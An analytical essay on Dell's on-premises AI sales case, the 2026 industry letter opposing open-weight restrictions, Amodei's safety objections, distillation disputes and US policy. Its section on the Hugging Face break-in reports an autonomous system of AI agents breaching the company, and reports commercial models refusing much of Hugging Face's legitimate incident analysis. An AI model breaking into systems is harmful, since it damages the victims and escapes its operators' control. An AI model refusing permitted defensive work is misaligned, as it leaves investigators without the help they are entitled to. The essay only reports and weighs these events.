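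Idle time is expensive because the company pays the same purchase price however little it uses the machine. ITPro's *Could rising token costs boost interest in on-premises hardware?* (2026) reported that Jeff Clarke called a powerful local computer "a free, unmetered token generator". Dell's example was a developer whose agents used a billion tokens in a day and ran up a cloud bill of $3,400. The $135,000 workstation costs about $5,750 a month over two years, so it would be cheaper than the cloud only if the developer had at least two such days a month.

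Falling prices are a bigger risk. According to Dell's account of Clarke's 2026 keynote, model prices fell by roughly 80% in a year. If the $2 price in the example kept falling steadily at that rate, the company would avoid about $320,000 in bills in total, so the server would never earn back its price, even if electricity and staff were free. Prices may not keep falling so fast, and a company whose use grows could get more out of the same server. Clarke stressed that token use was exploding. But if Dell counts that growth as a reason to buy, it also has to count the fall in prices.

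Price per token can also mislead, because models need different numbers of tokens to do the same job. Reflection reports that Beam 1.0 reasons about as well as leading open models while using roughly a third as many reasoning tokens. A cheap model that makes more mistakes takes up more of its users' time, and that time can easily cost more than the tokens.

The outside analysts ITPro interviewed didn't dismiss Dell's case. Don Gentile of Hyperframe Research said that companies running large AI systems all the time can get more stable costs by owning their equipment, and that the cloud suits experiments and fast starts. That seems right, since owning can save a lot of money for a company with heavy, steady use and a local model that does the job well enough. A company that can't yet predict its use should probably rent first.

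### How much companies use the Hub

Neither Dell nor Hugging Face appears to have published figures on how many companies use the Hub, and there seem to be no independent ones. Dell says more than 5,000 customers have its AI Factory, but that is a much broader package than the Hub.

The best clue to which models customers use is the list of those the Hub has dropped. Its policy is to remove an outdated model after several months without any sign of use. On 5 October 2025 it removed ten entries, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, little more than a year after that model's release. Three others were training-only versions of Gemma, Mistral and Mixtral. The removals are weak evidence that few customers wanted the largest model or fine-tuned the older ones through the Hub. Customers may have moved on to newer models, and Hugging Face can't easily see what a company does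 with a copy it runs offline.

Dell also says that over half of agentic work runs on open-weight models, which would suggest a large market for the Hub. The figure comes from Dell's own analysis of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models in the cloud. Those users ran open models on rented computers, so the figure doesn't measure demand for running them on Dell hardware.

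## The 2026 industry letter and the dispute over open weights

Many of the strongest models in the Hub's catalogue come from China, and in July 2026 American companies seemed at risk of losing the right to use them. Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K2.6, had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) reported that White House officials said Moonshot had built it by stealing the capabilities of a model made by Anthropic, an American developer of closed models. On 21 July, SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent was considering penalties.

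Three days later, Dell, Meta, Hugging Face and 22 other organizations published an open letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. The letter names no individual signatories, so it is not a statement by Roese.

### The signatories' case

Nvidia posted the letter as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Much of it extends Dell's sales arguments to national policy. The letter argues that open weights let businesses and universities build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. It says open weights also spread competition from model developers to the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications, and let customers avoid dependence on one supplier, keep control of their data, and own whatever they add to a model.

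The signatories cite no studies or figures for these claims, but most are plausible. The Hub's customers can replace one developer's model with another's in an afternoon. The claim about data is weaker because privacy depends on where a model runs, as Dell's deal with Cohere showed.

The signatories admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still oppose a ban. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models, and that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can examine. They also say that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure for the country.

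They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the government to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models.

### Later signatures and the Open Secure AI Alliance

OpenAI and Google, which both sell mostly closed models, signed the letter over the weekend of 25–26 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. OpenAI seems to have signed before Google, because TechRadar found it on the list while Google was still missing. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Microsoft's longer copy of the letter (2026) lists Dell's hardware rivals Lenovo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), but not Anthropic.

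On 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Dell is a founding member. The Open Source Security Foundation, whose board includes Roese, supports the alliance, but that doesn't show that he helped set it up. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes contributions from several members, including HPE's work on verifying agents' identities and Hugging Face's Safetensors, a file format for weights that, unlike pickle files, can't run hidden code. It mentions Dell only in the list of members.

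Dell has also referred to an "American Open-Source Alliance". No separate body of that name seems to exist, and Dell probably meant this one.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join the alliance at its launch. But all three belong to Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that the alliance builds on and that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. Their absence therefore doesn't show that they oppose open-source security work.

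### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on the day the alliance launched. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he rejected the accusation that his company wanted to protect its business from open competitors. In a statement that Anthropic published, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition for at least some uses, and give customers more control.

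He objects to their claims about safety. If the developer of a closed model discovers that people are using it to plan attacks, the developer can block those users, change the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open model can't do any of this to copies people have already downloaded. Built-in safeguards don't solve the problem, because fine-tuning can remove them, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also warned in *Beyond the Binary*.

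Nvidia replies that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". That is true, but Amodei argues that closed models are easier to monitor and withdraw.

In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it abruptly switched the models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The incident shows that a developer can withdraw a closed model quickly, but also that customers can lose access when they have done nothing wrong. It is the best real example so far of the outside disruption that Roese said local models would protect companies from.

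The signatories' claim about defenders is strongest for cybersecurity, where a company can use a model to find and fix holes in its own software before an attacker finds them. Amodei doubts that it holds for biology. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon, with materials that are easy to get, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He presents this as a worry that testing should settle, rather than as an established fact, but the letter, which doesn't mention biology, should have answered it.

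The two sides also disagree about whether openness leads to better safeguards. Researchers can study a model more closely when they have the weights, so the signatories are probably right that more people will find its flaws. But people who already have copies must install any fix themselves, and attackers won't install one.

### Testing before release

Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The signatories prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for proof of harm is easier to defend when the developer can withdraw the model afterwards. With open weights, the proof may come too late, which is a good reason to test the most powerful open models before release.

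This could restrict open models more than Amodei's statement suggests. A realistic test must assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards, so the model might fail where a closed model with the same abilities would pass. Unless developers find safeguards that survive fine-tuning, mandatory testing could effectively ban the release of the most capable open models. Amodei points to recent research on training methods that might make open models safer, but he calls it only promising.

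He also says testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to it. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be in danger too. Without an agreement, American developers might hold back models while Chinese ones went on publishing theirs. An article in Just Security similarly argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models without slowing China down.

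Tech Policy Press published a position between the two. It calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says the industry campaign went too far, because developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Amodei could accept nearly all of that. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should have to prove what before a very capable model is released.

Dean Ball of OpenAI objected that open weights discourage companies from investing in better models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that he misunderstood how markets create value. OpenAI signed the letter within days of that exchange. Meta's decision to keep its newest models closed suggests that developers see some disadvantage in giving their best work away, though Meta has continued to publish other models.

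### How far open models trail closed ones

The size of the gap determines how soon the abilities that worry Amodei reach models nobody can withdraw. In an opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the best open models about 15% behind closed ones in performance and thought the gap might keep closing. That percentage doesn't measure the delay in time. Amodei says distillation can bring China's best models within a few months of America's.

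In a few months, defenders could use the closed model to find and fix software flaws before an open model of similar ability appears, but that is much too short a time to develop a vaccine. The delay hardly matters to most of Dell's customers, since a model from last spring can still summarize contracts. A smaller gap makes it easier for Dell to sell open models to the rest, but it also means governments have to take Amodei's objection more seriously.

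### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. When the company announced the breach on 16 July, it didn't know which model the agents ran on. OpenAI later said that they ran on its own models, including one it had not released, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*.

Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried models from commercial providers, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. The AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent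 none of the attack data or stolen credentials outside the company.

The alliance's founders cite this as proof that defenders need open models. It is good evidence that defenders need a model they can run themselves and that won't refuse their requests, and Hugging Face advises other companies to have one ready before an attack. A closed developer could meet the same need by supplying a less restricted model for verified defenders to install, although the model that worked in July was open.

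Some supporters of open models claim more than Hugging Face did. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says that access to open models was the only reason Hugging Face could analyse the attack and fix the problem. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis, but doesn't say that its repairs, which included closing the hole, rebuilding systems and replacing credentials, depended on an open model. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

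Axios called the break-in a live test of Amodei's argument, but it offers mixed evidence. The agents ran on closed models that OpenAI controlled, so keeping the weights secret did not prevent the attack. However, OpenAI could still change or shut down the models. If criminals had been running a similar model from downloaded weights, its developer could not have stopped them. A model that helps any investigator who asks will also help attackers.

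Dell's customers had some reassurance, because Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and verified that its published software, including container images, was clean.

### Who gains from open weights

Dell gains when companies run open models in-house on its servers, and so does Nvidia, which sells the chips in them. If the government granted the letter's request for more computing power for researchers, hardware companies would also get more orders.

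Closed developers have the opposite interest. Axios notes that widespread open models could turn AI into a commodity and reduce profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepare to go public. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain most from a crackdown on open models, although OpenAI and Google later signed the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that White House adviser David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he exaggerates AI's dangers to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

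These commercial interests don't settle whether the arguments are right. Dell would make money from its claims about open weights whether they were true or false, and a warning from Anthropic about a virus would not make the virus less dangerous. The interests are a reason to check for missing evidence and to see whether people who don't share them agree. The letter, for example, does not discuss biology. Amodei's estimates of the effect of restricting chips and distillation also need checking, because those restrictions would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

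An argument also carries more weight when it goes against the interest of the person making it. Amodei opposes barring American businesses from using Chinese open models, even though he acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting rivals' free products, but that is weaker evidence because signing required little of them and both publish some open models.

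### Distillation and Chinese models

A developer distils a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. This takes far less computing power than teaching the model the same things from scratch. Companies often distil their own models, as Meta did to make Glimmer. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model on a huge scale when the competitor forbids it.

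Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic's Fable, according to Defense One (2026). Bessent said the government supported open source, but that open source "is not open season on American IP". Stan reported in *White House* (2026) that another official claimed Moonshot had also used banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House's account.

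There is good evidence that the practice is common. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). That makes the accusation against Moonshot more believable but doesn't prove it.

The defences are apparently working too. Anthropic introduced new ones in October, and in November The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that such safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. If the sources are right, distillation was an important part of Z.ai's progress, and closed developers can limit it without any restriction on open weights. Amodei and the signatories both favour targeted legal and commercial measures, so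 they disagree less on this than the public argument suggests.

### US policy at the end of 2026

The U.S. government appears not to have banned Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, by mid-October, the government had neither put their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on the practice.

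*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August the White House planned to exempt American companies' open-weight models from its voluntary safety review of advanced AI. The plan gave the signatories more than their letter had asked for, and it conflicts with Amodei's view that open and closed models should face the same tests.

The government has instead restricted access to computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some uses of advanced American chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese developers had been renting them. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Officials might prefer this approach because, according to Khawam's analysis, export controls can't recover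 weights that are already public, so they have to work at an earlier stage.

The clearest restriction on users is in the 2026 defence spending law, which bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using certain foreign AI systems, as WilmerHale explains in *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The law names DeepSeek, but Freshfields points out that it also covers AI from any company based in China. The Pentagon can grant exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism.

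### Running Chinese models on Dell hardware

All five Chinese models that Dell added to the Hub in 2026 therefore appear to fall under the defence law. The rule depends on who developed the model, so it applies even if a contractor runs the model on a Dell server in Texas with no internet connection. A contractor would need legal advice before using one of these models, even for internal work, and should ask which base model any fine-tuned model was built from.

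Other American companies can use the models within their licences, but sanctions might make it risky to deal with a developer or pay it for support. Lawfare also discusses holding companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such liability could affect Hugging Face and make new versions harder to get through the Hub.

A government can forbid a company from using a model even if the company has a local copy. A company that relies on Kimi or DeepSeek can reduce this risk by testing an American or European model on the same tasks now. The next Chinese release will probably also take longer to arrive.
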